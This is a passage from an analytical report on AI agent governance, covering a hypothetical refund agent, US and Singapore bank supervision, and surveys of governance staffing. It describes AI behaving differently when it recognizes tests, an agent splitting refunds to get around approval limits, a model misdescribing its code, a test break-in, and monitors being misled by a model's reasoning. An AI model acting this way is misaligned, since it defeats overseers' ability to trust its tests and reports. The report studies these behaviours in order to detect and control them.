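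The retailer's agents share case notes, so they don't need a secret channel. If one agent splits a refund into three payments and records the case as resolved, the others can read how it did so. The retailer could test for this by planting a bad example in the notes and checking whether the refund agent copies it. It could also keep new decisions out of the shared notes until someone has checked a sample of them. Vaid similarly recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

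### Approvals that depend on tests

An approval based on tests relies on the agent behaving in use much as it did in testing. If the agent behaves better when it recognizes a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in use, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone.

The size of the error depends on how often the model recognizes a test and how much this changes its behavior. Suppose the refund agent splits 10% of large refunds in ordinary work but only 1% when it recognizes a test, and that it recognizes 80% of tests. The testers would measure:

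0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would make the testers more confident in the 2.8% figure without bringing them closer to the true 10%. More realistic tests would help because the agent would recognize fewer of them.

Recent models recognize tests fairly often. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a document describing its abilities and risks, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models had. Models don't always mention it when they recognize a test, so Anthropic also looks for signs of this in their internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of that model's behavioral audits, the signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice it made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three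 earlier models.

A high figure doesn't prove that the model behaves worse outside tests. The choice could be minor, and a model might recognize a test and still act as it otherwise would. cheema complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much test awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a company buying access to the model can't tell how far to discount the results.

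*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that tried to measure the effect. peralice gave two Claude models a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut, and in some runs added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. With this line, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 7% of the time instead of 34%. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. peralice tested only one environment and calls the work very tentative. If the result holds up, Fable 5.2 behaves better than Fable 5.1, but its test results are harder to trust.

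Test awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is in real work. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, the models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they thought something about the situation was fake. Such a test would overstate the danger only if the model correctly recognized real work, which Mythos 5 did not. A reviewer therefore can't correct for test awareness by adding a fixed safety margin to every test result.

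Most deployers do little testing themselves and rely on the vendor's statements. The privacy officer, the security team and the data scientist may each ask whether the vendor has tested its model for harmful behavior, and all three may receive the same system card. If the vendor's tests were misleading, all three approvals are wrong for the same reason, so having three provides less protection than it appears to.

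The vendor may also change its assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, cites an earlier finding that Claude Fable 5 posed "very low alignment risk". In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low rather than very low, because recent incidents had made the company less certain. A retailer that approved an agent in July based on the first rating should have reviewed the approval in September. The usual DPIA or security form would not prompt that review, because neither the data nor the permissions had changed.

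An outside review helps, but it has a similar weakness. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, though not negligible. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is sensible evidence, but a lack of known incidents can also mean that nobody has found them yet. An early version of the same model broke into outside systems during a test in January, and Anthropic didn't discover this until August, although the break-in was not part of the public record METR relied on.

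### What security teams and auditors can already do

The existing offices can make a strong reply, because some of these problems are older than AI. Security teams have long dealt with insiders, employees who misuse their legitimate access. They give each person only the permissions their job requires, separate the power to request a payment from the power to approve it, and record who did what. These controls also work on agents. If the refund agent can pay a customer no more than $50 in any 30 days without approval, it can't avoid the limit by splitting a payment, whatever it is trying to achieve.

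Auditors would recognize the split refund because it resembles a practice they already check for. Employees sometimes divide a large purchase into several small ones to stay below an approval limit, so auditors search for repeated payments to the same supplier. To find split refunds, they would only need to search for repeated refunds to the same customer.

Auditors also don't rely on the explanations of the people they are checking. They ask the bank for the balance instead of accepting the company's figure, and sometimes count the stock unannounced. Two findings about AI support this approach. Anthropic tested a monitoring system, itself an AI model, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions, the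 monitor flagged about 50%. peralice also thought at first that an automatic grader had wrongly flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, because the model's descriptions of its work sounded honest, but the code used different numbers from the ones the model had described.

However, looking only at actions can miss attacks. In the incident involving an unreleased Anthropic research model, the same monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not remarked on the harm it was causing. Anthropic thinks this may be because the record alone didn't make it clear that anyone had been harmed. An auditor needs both the agent's explanation and an independent record of its actions, from a system the agent can't edit. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts METR examined in its investigation at OpenAI were spoofed.

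Agents differ from employees in other ways. An employee who cheats risks losing their job, and most of their colleagues don't share the same flaw. If a retailer runs 50 copies of one refund agent, all 50 have nearly identical tendencies, and the threat of dismissal doesn't deter them. Surprise inspections are also harder to carry out. They work on people because people can't tell when they will happen, but to surprise an agent, testers have to create a situation that it can't distinguish from real work, which Anthropic finds difficult even with its own models.

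Privacy offices also have help, because data protection authorities have begun to publish on agents, which should make it easier to decide which questions to add to a DPIA. The law provides less help, since the major regulations are older than the use of agents. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) gives agents their own category partly for this reason. All three work for Eticas, an audit firm that sells AI risk assessments.

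### From a question to a test

Galdon Clavell and colleagues also explain why adding a question isn't always enough. Any privacy officer would include the risk that a model might reveal personal data someone has given it. They use published 2023 results for GPT-4 to show how a tester would measure this risk for email addresses. With no encouragement, the model disclosed the address in 0% of trials. The rate was 51% after the tester showed the model one example of such a disclosure, and 84% after three.

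A vendor could truthfully answer "no" to the privacy officer's question based on the first test. An average of the three results would be 45%, which describes none of them. The firm grades the model on its worst result, here an E, the lowest possible grade. The method is still current, although the model is long out of date. The answer on the form largely depends on how hard someone decides to push the model.

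The same division between a question and a test runs through the refund agent's other problems:

| Gap | What a new question or rule can do | What requires technical skill |
|---|---|---|
| Data flows that nobody planned | List every system the agent can reach, and remove those it doesn't need | Reconstruct from the logs which data the agent used, and why |
| An unforeseen route to the goal | Limit each customer's total refunds, and search for split payments | Give the agent tasks it can't properly complete, and see what it tries |
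| Harm through permitted actions | State what the agent must never do, and have a lawyer read a sample of its emails | Build a monitor that can judge the effect of a whole series of actions |
| Errors passed between agents | Record which agents read each other's notes, and check decisions before sharing them | Test several agents together with a planted error |
| Recognition of tests | Record which approvals rely on the vendor's tests, and review them when its assessment changes | Create realistic tests, and measure how far the agent's behavior changes when it recognizes one |

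Existing offices can do nearly everything in the middle column without AI specialists, and doing so would prevent or limit a good deal of the harm. Restricting access and enforcing payment limits are especially useful because they work even if every test of the model was misleading. For agents with a narrow job, the case against existing reviews is therefore weaker than it looks.

A competent data scientist could do some of the work in the right-hand column, such as planting a bad example in the case notes. Creating tests that a model can't recognize as tests is much harder, and a deployer is unlikely to manage it alone if a frontier developer struggles. Moving the review from the privacy office to a new AI office would help only if the new office had people who could do this work.

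A retailer that can't run these tests can still reduce the harm from a wrong approval. If the agent handles complaints from 2,000 customers a month and can pay each of them at most $50 a month, the retailer can't lose more than $100,000 a month in improper refunds, regardless of how the agent behaved in testing. A finance manager can decide whether that loss is acceptable without knowing anything about language models. The limit doesn't protect customers whose valid claims the agent refuses, so the retailer would also need to let them appeal to a person.

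## How bank supervisors have answered the question

Unlike the retailer, a bank that wants to use an AI agent has a team that challenges models before anyone relies on them. American bank supervisors have encouraged this since 2011. In 2026 they decided that the guidance those teams follow should not cover agents, at least for now, but also that banks did not need to treat AI as a separate kind of risk.

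### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees large national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk in April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve's reference number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The guidance became the standard text for managing the models behind lending, stress tests and capital calculations.

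*Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in American Banker, explains that the 2011 guidance suited credit models, whose behavior a bank can understand before using them. The same approach still worked for machine learning, though with more difficulty. A machine learning model that detects fraud may be much harder to explain than an old credit score, but it also gives each payment a probability of fraud, which validators can compare with the frauds the bank later confirms.

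On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 text. The OCC issued the new guidance as Bulletin 2026-13, and the Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its handbook booklet on the subject, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. The agencies left generative and agentic AI, such as a bank's customer service agent, out of the new guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other machine learning models, such as a bank's fraud model.

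The agent would have fit the agencies' definition of a model poorly even without the exclusion. They define a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into "quantitative estimates", and an agent that moves a customer's money doesn't necessarily produce an estimate.

Banks are still expected to control the agents that the guidance excludes. In a footnote to the joint text, published in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the agencies tell banks to use their general risk management and governance practices to choose controls for anything the guidance leaves out. A bank can therefore voluntarily apply the guidance's principles to an agent or design other controls.

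The agencies' closest statement on who should do the work is that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the bank structures its risk management function. Reviewers must still provide expert, independent criticism, which the agencies call "effective challenge", and the agencies warn about conflicts of interest between model developers and validators. Either a model risk team or an AI office could meet these conditions. A bank can also use outside reviewers if it supervises them properly.

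The agencies also promised to ask for comments "in the near future" on model risk management and, in particular, on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Such a request would let banks describe how they already use agents before anyone writes rules for them. Five months after the April guidance, generative AI was still outside the federal framework for model risk, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

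### The state examination guide

State supervisors moved first to fill this gap. On 16 September, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released a guide to help state examiners assess AI, according to its announcement on Targeted News Service. The guide covers state-chartered banks and nonbank financial companies that need a state license. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that it contains questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and tiers for sorting uses by risk. PYMNTS reports that it covers generative AI.

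State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, Pape notes, though many of these banks are small. That makes the state guide more important, because the April guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. For example, a bank with $900 million in assets might buy a chatbot that answers questions about mortgages. The bank is far below that threshold, and the April guidance also excludes the chatbot. The state guide gives examiners a list of questions they can ask, and the bank can read the list before it signs the contract.

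A list of documents that examiners might request can also change what a bank does, because somebody has to produce them. If the bank has no test results to show, the gap is obvious. But a small bank may hand over what its vendor provides, and the examiner then has to judge whether the vendor's tests were any good.

### The OCC's sixteen components

The OCC published its own framework for examiners on 4 November. The Reuters report *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) attributes the "first-ever" description to the OCC. The state guide had come out seven weeks earlier, so the description can only be true of federal guidance.

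The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) uses the term in its title for the technologies that earlier documents called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". An ordinary customer service chatbot is therefore "Super Intelligence", or SI, in an OCC document. The title is misleading for readers who know the term from debates about AI safety, where it usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities. The OCC took the term from a September White House executive order. The OCC says it prepared the framework with the help of SI and that a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

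Its most important instruction is that examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. AI can create or increase risks that banks already manage, and banks should handle those risks under the existing categories. Suppose an agent wrongly tells 3,000 borrowers that they can skip a payment. The bank has a compliance problem because it misled its customers, an operational problem because a system failed, and a credit problem if some borrowers fall behind. It would record the incident under all three headings, without adding a fourth for AI.

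Banks also don't have to define a separate risk appetite for AI. A risk appetite is the amount of risk a board is willing to accept, such as a limit on losses from fraud. A board can still set one for AI, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

The framework has sixteen components, which describe how AI could affect controls that banks already have. The OCC doesn't assign the components to particular departments. A large bank could divide them like this, with questions based partly on Morrison Foerster's summary:

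| Likely owner | Components | A question to ask about an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Business department | Purpose and permitted use; human oversight; documentation | What may the agent do, and who can start it? |
| Model risk team | Risk classification; model risk management; testing; performance monitoring | Could a rare failure do serious harm even if average results are good? |
| Data and privacy staff | Data governance; privacy | What new data do its prompts and logs create? |
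| Compliance staff | Compliance | Can the bank explain a decision to the customer it affects? |
| Security and IT staff | Cybersecurity; operational resilience | Could an attacker make use of the agent's permissions? |
| Procurement staff | Third-party and vendor risk | Can the vendor change the model without telling the bank? |
| Senior managers and the board | Governance and accountability; reporting | Which executive is accountable for it? |
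| Internal auditors | Internal audit and independent challenge | Did the other reviews take place, and were they any good? |

A typical large bank has every owner in the table. The model risk team keeps a large share of the work even though the April guidance excludes agents. Morrison Foerster reports that some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for agents if the bank adapts them to systems whose answers vary and which vendors keep updating. The OCC's framework thus lets examiners cover by analogy some of what the April guidance left out.

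The agencies found the model risk guidance too narrow for agents, but neither the April text nor the November framework suggests taking agents away from the team that applies it. Leaving agents with that team is reasonable, since it already has an inventory and the standing to object, and a new AI office wouldn't start with a better method for testing agents.

The OCC's instruction gives some support to the case for existing offices, but it covers how examiners classify risks, not how a bank should organize its staff. A bank could set up an AI office with 30 staff and still record every AI failure as an operational, compliance or credit risk. The framework neither requires a dedicated AI body nor advises against one.

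Morrison Foerster mentions a new concern for which no office is obviously responsible: outside AI agents that interact with a bank through its normal channels. For example, a customer's own AI assistant might log in and ask for a transfer. The bank didn't build, buy or approve the assistant, so procurement has no contract with its maker and the model risk team has no model to test. The security team can check whether the customer authorized the login, but someone must also decide what the assistant may do after logging in.

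### Consequence, autonomy and human oversight

The OCC suggests classifying an AI system by the potential consequences of a failure, how much agency the bank has transferred to the system, and how closely people oversee it, more than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps employees with internal drafts.

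Suppose a bank has an agent of the first kind, which pays customers' bills when they fall due. On the first of each month it pays 50,000 bills averaging $100, or $5 million in total. If a fault makes it pay them all twice, the bank has to recover the extra $5 million from thousands of landlords, utilities and other recipients, and some customers' accounts may be overdrawn in the meantime. The bank also has an advanced language model that drafts reports for credit analysts, who can correct mistakes in a draft before anyone lends money.

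The bill-paying agent would probably not have counted as a model under the April guidance, even if the agencies had not excluded agentic AI, because their definition leaves out rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The guidance also treats complexity as one source of a model's inherent risk, though it considers the model's purpose and importance to the business as well. Considering complexity makes sense for a credit model, whose calculations may hide mistakes. It is less helpful for an agent, because even a very simple one can do a lot of damage if it has access to a payment system.

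More oversight can reduce the risk. Morrison Foerster distinguishes between a human in the loop, who reviews and approves an action before it happens, and a human on the loop, who monitors the system with the authority and practical ability to intervene. Approving 50,000 routine bills one by one would be impractical, but an employee could watch the running total and stop the agent if it passes $5.5 million. If the agent had paid every bill once and started again, this would limit the duplicate payments to about $500,000. The employee needs a switch that works within seconds, because someone who has to open an IT ticket and wait an hour lacks the practical ability to intervene.

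The drafting model could also become riskier if analysts get used to good drafts and stop checking the figures, because it would then in effect be deciding part of the loan application. The bank should then put it in a higher tier, even though neither the software nor its official purpose has changed. Other factors in Morrison Foerster's summary include whether the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data is and which other systems depend on the result. A bank may reassess a system after a material change but might not notice a gradual change in how employees use it.

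### Singapore's cross-functional committee

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, took a different approach in guidelines it proposed in November 2025. They covered generative AI and agents as well as older kinds of AI, and applied to financial institutions generally, not just banks. Under the proposal, a firm with material exposure to AI risk would set up a cross-functional committee to oversee that risk. MAS planned to give firms 12 months to transition after it issued the final guidelines.

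The committee would draw its members from existing offices, so it has a lot in common with the divided model. Privacy and security staff would keep their reviews but would also meet to consider the firm's use of AI as a whole. The OCC has no such requirement, and it says explicitly that its framework doesn't imply any duty to aggregate AI risk across the bank.

This difference matters if many systems depend on the same vendor. Suppose 18 of a bank's 24 AI systems use one company's model. The compliance department handles five of them, the fraud department six and customer service seven. Each department has a backup plan, but all three plans move work to the same 40 employees. If the vendor's model fails for a day, the plans can't all work. A cross-functional committee with a shared inventory would have a good chance of noticing the conflict beforehand.

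An American bank can also find the problem. The April guidance recommends looking at how models depend on one another, and Morrison Foerster includes concentrations among the things a bank may report to its senior managers under the OCC's framework. But the April guidance excludes the model in question, and reporting concentrations under the OCC's framework is optional. MAS would make a particular group responsible for looking for the problem.

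The two approaches also differ on classification. MAS proposed assessing the importance of an AI use by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Impact and reliance resemble the OCC's consequence and transfer of agency, but the OCC plays down complexity. Keeping complexity as a criterion has some merit because complex systems are harder to test and their failures are harder to predict, but it shouldn't dominate, as the bill-paying agent shows.

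A committee of 12 that meets every two months can't react quickly when an agent misbehaves, and its members may not feel responsible between meetings. The bank would still have to name someone to stop the agent.

### Whether banks have a standard to follow

Critics of the American approach argue that it leaves banks to work out the hardest part by themselves. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes this complaint about the April guidance, especially its treatment of agents. It cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps in coverage. The percentage is less alarming than it sounds, because there can't have been many such lawsuits in 2021, when few people used generative AI. The insurance gaps are a better argument, since a bank without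 coverage would pay for an agent's mistakes itself.

None of the federal documents binds a bank. The agencies state that failing to follow the April guidance won't lead to supervisory criticism. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC's framework doesn't set expectations for banks, and banks aren't expected to use it to assess themselves. Schroeder observes that banks nonetheless tend to comply closely with such guidance. They will probably prepare for the questions they expect an examiner to ask.

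Banks can prepare for examiners' questions, but they have no agreed minimum standard to meet. Suppose one bank tests its payment agent for six weeks, including on requests the agent can't properly fulfill, and another only reads the vendor's safety report. Both can truthfully say they followed their own risk management practices, so an examiner who thinks the second bank did too little has no shared standard to cite.

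State attorneys general have asked Congress to take the opposite approach from the agencies that excluded agentic AI, according to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has called on regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism. If those policies stay, an examiner who finds a badly controlled agent may struggle to make the bank fix it.

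Patrick Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is more optimistic. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, he accepts that the federal guidance stopped short of making rules, but argues that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. His article appeared in September, and the OCC took a similar view less than six weeks later when it based its framework on existing controls.

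The April guidance supports him on one point. The agencies won't criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. Consumer protection and lending laws also apply whether a person or an agent makes the decision. If the bill-paying agent sends out $5 million twice, the bank's controls were clearly inadequate, whether or not there is a rule about AI.

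The American Banker piece on regulatory silence adds that a fixed framework would soon be out of date, and calls traditional validation before deployment "nearly impossible" for tools that vendors update continuously. It warns that not using AI is also risky for banks. Attackers can use AI to find weaknesses in a bank's software, so a bank that spends a year validating a defensive tool may be less safe than one that deploys it sooner. This is a good reason to review defensive tools faster, but a weak reason to omit minimum requirements for agents that move customers' money.

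Banks that want more detail can use the AI risk framework for the financial sector that the Treasury Department issued in February. Kuehner-Hebert (2026), in *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks*, reports that this framework and a lexicon of AI terms were the first of six planned resources. According to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*, the framework has 230 control objectives. The problem is closer to too much guidance than too little, since a small bank could spend months on these objectives without learning which few an examiner would insist on.

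Banks lack a minimum standard for agents, as the critics say, but Harker is right that examiners can act without one. Their existing tools work best after a visible failure or when a control is plainly missing. They are less useful when a bank has tested its agent and the dispute is about whether the tests were hard enough. A short minimum standard would help in those disputes without tying banks to current technology. For instance, regulators could require a tested way to stop any agent that moves money, a limit on its total payments, and a new test whenever the vendor changes the model. An existing model risk team could apply all three, though it would need people who can design the test.

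## Who has the skills and the staff

Few organizations have someone who can design a hard test for an AI agent. Existing offices would have to train such a person, and a dedicated AI body would have to hire one. Surveys show fairly well which offices oversee AI and how many people they can spare for it, but they show much less about how well those people do the work.

### Which offices have the job

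The most detailed figures come from the survey that Sentinella and colleagues used for their report. The IAPP carried it out in spring 2024 and published the results in April 2025. More than 670 people in 45 countries and territories answered, and 77% of them said their organization was working on AI governance. For the six offices that most often led this work, the results were:

| Office in charge | Share of organizations | AI governance budget below $100,000 | Recruiting AI governance professionals |
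|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 22% | 66% | 8% |
| Legal and compliance | 22% | 66% | 8% |
| IT | 17% | 65% | 7% |
| Data governance | 10% | 48% | 8% |
| Ethics and compliance | 6% | 61% | 21% |
| Security | 5% | 71% | 3% |

The last two columns cover only the organizations where that office was in charge. Most of the rest gave the job to another existing department, such as risk management, or to their executives, and very few had a standalone AI department. The survey therefore compares existing offices with one another and can't show whether a dedicated AI body would have done better.

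In the United States, a budget of $100,000 would probably not cover one experienced machine learning engineer, so unless salaries came out of another budget, most of these offices couldn't have hired anyone able to test a model.

The survey also found that 39% of organizations had an AI governance committee, rising to 49% among those working on AI governance. But respondents could choose this answer if their committee discussed AI "among other topics". A data committee that added AI to its agenda would count, so the share with a committee mainly for AI must be lower.

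An office's skills are only one reason it ends up in charge of AI oversight. Sentinella and colleagues suspect that executives sometimes choose the easiest option among the departments they already control. At Randstad, oversight moved gradually from IT towards privacy and compliance after the chief technology officer left.

### What the confidence figures measure

In an IAPP survey, 52% of respondents were somewhat or totally confident that their organization could comply with the EU AI Act. The figure was 67% where privacy teams led AI oversight and 74% where ethics and compliance teams did, but only 36% where IT did. Sentinella and colleagues concluded that privacy teams and ethics and compliance teams were the better candidates to lead AI oversight, and that IT and internal audit were poor ones.

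This is the best quantitative evidence for putting privacy offices in charge, but it is weak. Respondents predicted how their organization would cope with a law that did not enter into force until that August, and nobody checked their predictions. A privacy officer who had studied the Act and found several gaps could easily have been less confident than a colleague who had only read a summary.

The ratings may also reflect who answered. "We're talking to privacy professionals, of course, which introduces a little bias," the IAPP's Ashley Casovan says in AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?*. Privacy professionals are rating their own office at companies where privacy is in charge, but another office where IT is in charge. If people rate their own work slightly higher than other people's, privacy would come out ahead of IT even if the two were equally good.

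Another problem is that the IAPP's survey total includes the 23% of respondents who said the Act didn't apply to them. Without them, the share who were confident rises from 52% to about 67%, the same as for privacy-led organizations. If the Act applied to every privacy-led organization in the sample, those organizations were no more confident than the average organization it covered. The report doesn't give the share outside the Act's scope for each office, but it does give it by the rank of the most senior person working on AI governance. Where that person was a senior vice president, 71% were confident and 12% were outside the Act's scope, compared with 52% and 28% where the person was a top executive. Leaving out the organizations that the Act doesn't cover roughly halves the gap in confidence between these two groups.

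Something similar probably lowered the score for IT. IT was in charge at 17% of the organizations in the sample, but at 28% of those that didn't use AI and 40% of those that weren't sure whether they did. Among organizations that didn't use AI, only 19% were confident and 46% said the Act didn't apply. Some IT departments may have scored badly because their employers had no reason to prepare.

Company size could explain part of the result for ethics and compliance. Organizations that put this office in charge averaged 43,460 employees, compared with 24,565 for the whole sample, and Sentinella and colleagues found that larger companies tended to be more confident. The sample also included only about 30 of these organizations, so 74% means about 22 respondents, and the true figure for such organizations could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 90%. The internal audit group seems to have had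 only eight members, so the 38% whom Sentinella and colleagues report as "not at all confident" would be three people.

Privacy-led organizations were only slightly less likely than IT-led ones to name a poor understanding of AI as an obstacle, though their confidence was 31 percentage points higher. Of all respondents, 49% named this obstacle. Privacy-led organizations made up 22% of the sample and 20% of those that named it, while IT-led ones made up 17% of the sample and 18% of those that named it. This suggests that a better understanding of AI explains little of the difference in confidence.

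Privacy staff may still have a real advantage. Privacy-led organizations were about as common among AI users as among non-users, so the explanation for IT doesn't apply to them. Privacy offices had also spent years complying with the GDPR, another long EU law that requires many assessments and records, so they could reasonably expect to manage the AI Act. But someone who is very good at complying with the AI Act can still miss a refund agent that splits payments to avoid a supervisor.

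A direct test of competence would be fairly simple. Researchers could give several companies' review teams the same AI agent with ten planted faults, and count how many each team found before approving it. They could then compare privacy offices, IT departments and dedicated AI teams on the same task. None of these surveys attempted anything like it.

The confidence figure has also been misreported as a measure of who is responsible for AI governance. AdExchanger reports that 67% of companies say "the primary responsibility for AI governance rests with the privacy function". The correct figure from the 2024 survey is 22%. AdExchanger doesn't name its source, but the mistake almost certainly comes from a one-page summary of the report by Sentinella and colleagues. According to the summary, 52% of organizations were confident of complying with the AI Act, rising to 67% "where primary responsibility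 for AI governance rests with the privacy function". Without the first half of that sentence, 67% looks like the share of companies that have chosen privacy. The summary also contains a smaller mistake. It gives 71% as the figure for organizations where the most senior AI governance professional is "at least" a senior vice president, although the full report gives lower figures for both of the higher ranks.

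The IAPP has run two more surveys since then, but neither produced a newer public comparison of offices. Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde (2025) describe a survey of more than 600 people, run between April and June 2025, in *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025*. In the published summary, they warn that separate departments may be unable to deal with risks that cross their boundaries, but they give no results by office. For the IAPP's *Navigate* (2026), nearly 600 respondents each chose the three most important risks to digital governance from a list of 22. Among them, 20% chose a lack of budget and resources, and 18% chose the business giving governance a lower priority. The newest public comparison of offices is therefore more than two years old, from before many companies had agents that could send emails or pay refunds.

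### Small teams and missing skills

Privacy offices are taking on AI work, though many have few people to spare. *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (Kanthasamy, Saniuk-Heinig and Fischer, 2024) found that over 80% of privacy professionals had been given at least one responsibility beyond their privacy work. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT audit, security and privacy workers, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its latest *State of Privacy* report and found that the median privacy team had five people, down from eight a year earlier.

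A cut like this reduces the time available for AI oversight by more than it reduces the team. If routine privacy work, such as answering customers' requests and checking contracts, keeps four people at the retailer busy, cutting the team from eight to five leaves one person for AI instead of four. The team shrinks by 38%, but the time available for AI falls by 75%. Customers' requests have legal deadlines, so the AI reviews are likely to wait.

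The fall from eight to five may exaggerate what happened at a typical company. ISACA doesn't survey the same teams each year, and reaching more small organizations would lower the median even if nobody had lost their job. In 2026, 47% of respondents said their technical privacy roles were understaffed and 37% said the same of legal and compliance roles. ISACA's *63 percent of privacy professionals find their jobs more stressful now* (2025) put the figures a year earlier at 46% and 38%. More respondents should have reported understaffing if most teams had lost three of their eight members, which gives some reason to doubt that the typical team shrank that much.

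In the 2026 survey, 43% of respondents said their privacy budget was underfunded. Half expected it to fall over the next year, and 22% expected it to rise. A company that gives AI oversight to its privacy office to save money may be relying on an office whose budget it is about to cut.

The missing skills are largely technical. ISACA found that 53% of respondents saw skills gaps among privacy professionals, most commonly in technical expertise (54%) and experience with different technologies (52%). Casovan told AdExchanger that AI governance work now ranges from writing policies and setting up committees to evaluating systems for bias and security risks. Employers still want people who understand regulation, but they also expect them to see beyond compliance and evaluate systems technically. Casovan notes that companies are also asking accountants and internal auditors to review AI systems,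 which raises the question of how to train them.

Sentinella and colleagues argue that training people in IT, privacy, compliance, ethics and legal departments "will be relatively easy" because they already work on matters close to AI. ISACA's survey gives this some support by showing that privacy offices can turn newcomers into competent privacy staff. In 55% of cases, at least half of the privacy staff had started their careers in a completely different field, and 48% of respondents said their teams were training colleagues from other areas who wanted to move into privacy.

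How hard it is to train a privacy lawyer to test an AI agent depends on the task. A few days' training should be enough for the lawyer to ask a vendor for separate error rates for customers who write in poor English. Deciding whether the vendor's sample was large enough takes some statistics. Building a test that the agent can't recognize as a test requires experience that even most machine learning engineers lack. "Relatively easy" is a fair description of the first task but much too hopeful for the last. Sentinella and colleagues seem to recognize this elsewhere in their report, saying that some of AI's risks call for expertise in computer science and model risk management.

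A dedicated AI body has to find the same scarce people as existing offices. Only 10 of the 671 respondents in the IAPP survey thought they would need no additional staff for AI governance over the next year. On average, organizations expected to need 9.8 people, yet only 8% were recruiting AI governance professionals, so most presumably planned to reassign existing employees. The report gives two figures for the share of respondents who had trouble finding qualified AI professionals, 23.5% in its text and 31% in a chart. Either way, more respondents (39%) complained about unclear expectations, and an organization will find it hard to recruit AI reviewers if it hasn't decided what they should do.

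The divided model needs fewer AI specialists because existing offices do most reviews, but a small central team can't make up for weak reviewers in those offices. If a security reviewer doesn't realize that the refund agent's shared case notes are a risk, the case will look routine and the specialists may never see it. An organization that uses this model therefore has to train its existing offices well enough to recognize hard cases, even if the specialists will resolve them.

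Size also determines which skills an organization can divide among different people. Sentinella and colleagues note that larger companies can split AI governance into several roles, while smaller ones look for one person who understands AI, has experience in risk and compliance, and can turn laws into workable policies. Few people have all of these skills, so a small company would probably do better to keep a competent privacy officer and hire an outside tester for a week before each risky release. In ISACA's survey, 36% of respondents said their teams were already using more contractors or consultants to fill gaps. Someone in-house still has to know what to ask the tester for.

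### Chief AI officers in companies

Many companies have responded by appointing a chief AI officer, but surveys disagree widely about how many. IBM (2026) reported in May that 76% of the organizations it surveyed had one, up from 26% a year earlier. JD Supra's *The State of AI* reports a survey of nearly 110 large companies in which 38.5% had a chief AI officer or an equivalent, up from 33.1%.

The two surveys asked different people. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026) describes a survey of 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries or regions and 21 industries, conducted from February to April. The smaller survey covered Fortune 1000 companies and global brands, and its title describes the participants as AI and data leaders. A chief executive might count a technology chief who has taken charge of AI, but a data executive might count only someone with the actual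 title.

IBM's increase is hard to take literally, because it would mean that half of the organizations surveyed had created a new executive post within about a year. A change in the sample or the question's wording could easily explain much of it. IBM also sells AI and advises companies on using it, and its study recommends appointing a chief AI officer. The smaller survey's rise is more believable, but its five percentage points represent only about six of roughly 110 companies.

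Neither figure measures how many companies employ someone mainly to oversee AI. IBM wants a chief AI officer with "real authority to orchestrate transformation", which means getting the company to use more AI. In the smaller survey, most companies without this officer had the chief data officer or a similar executive lead AI. The data officer's job is also commercial, since 85.5% of companies said the role concentrates on innovation and creating value, with compliance secondary.

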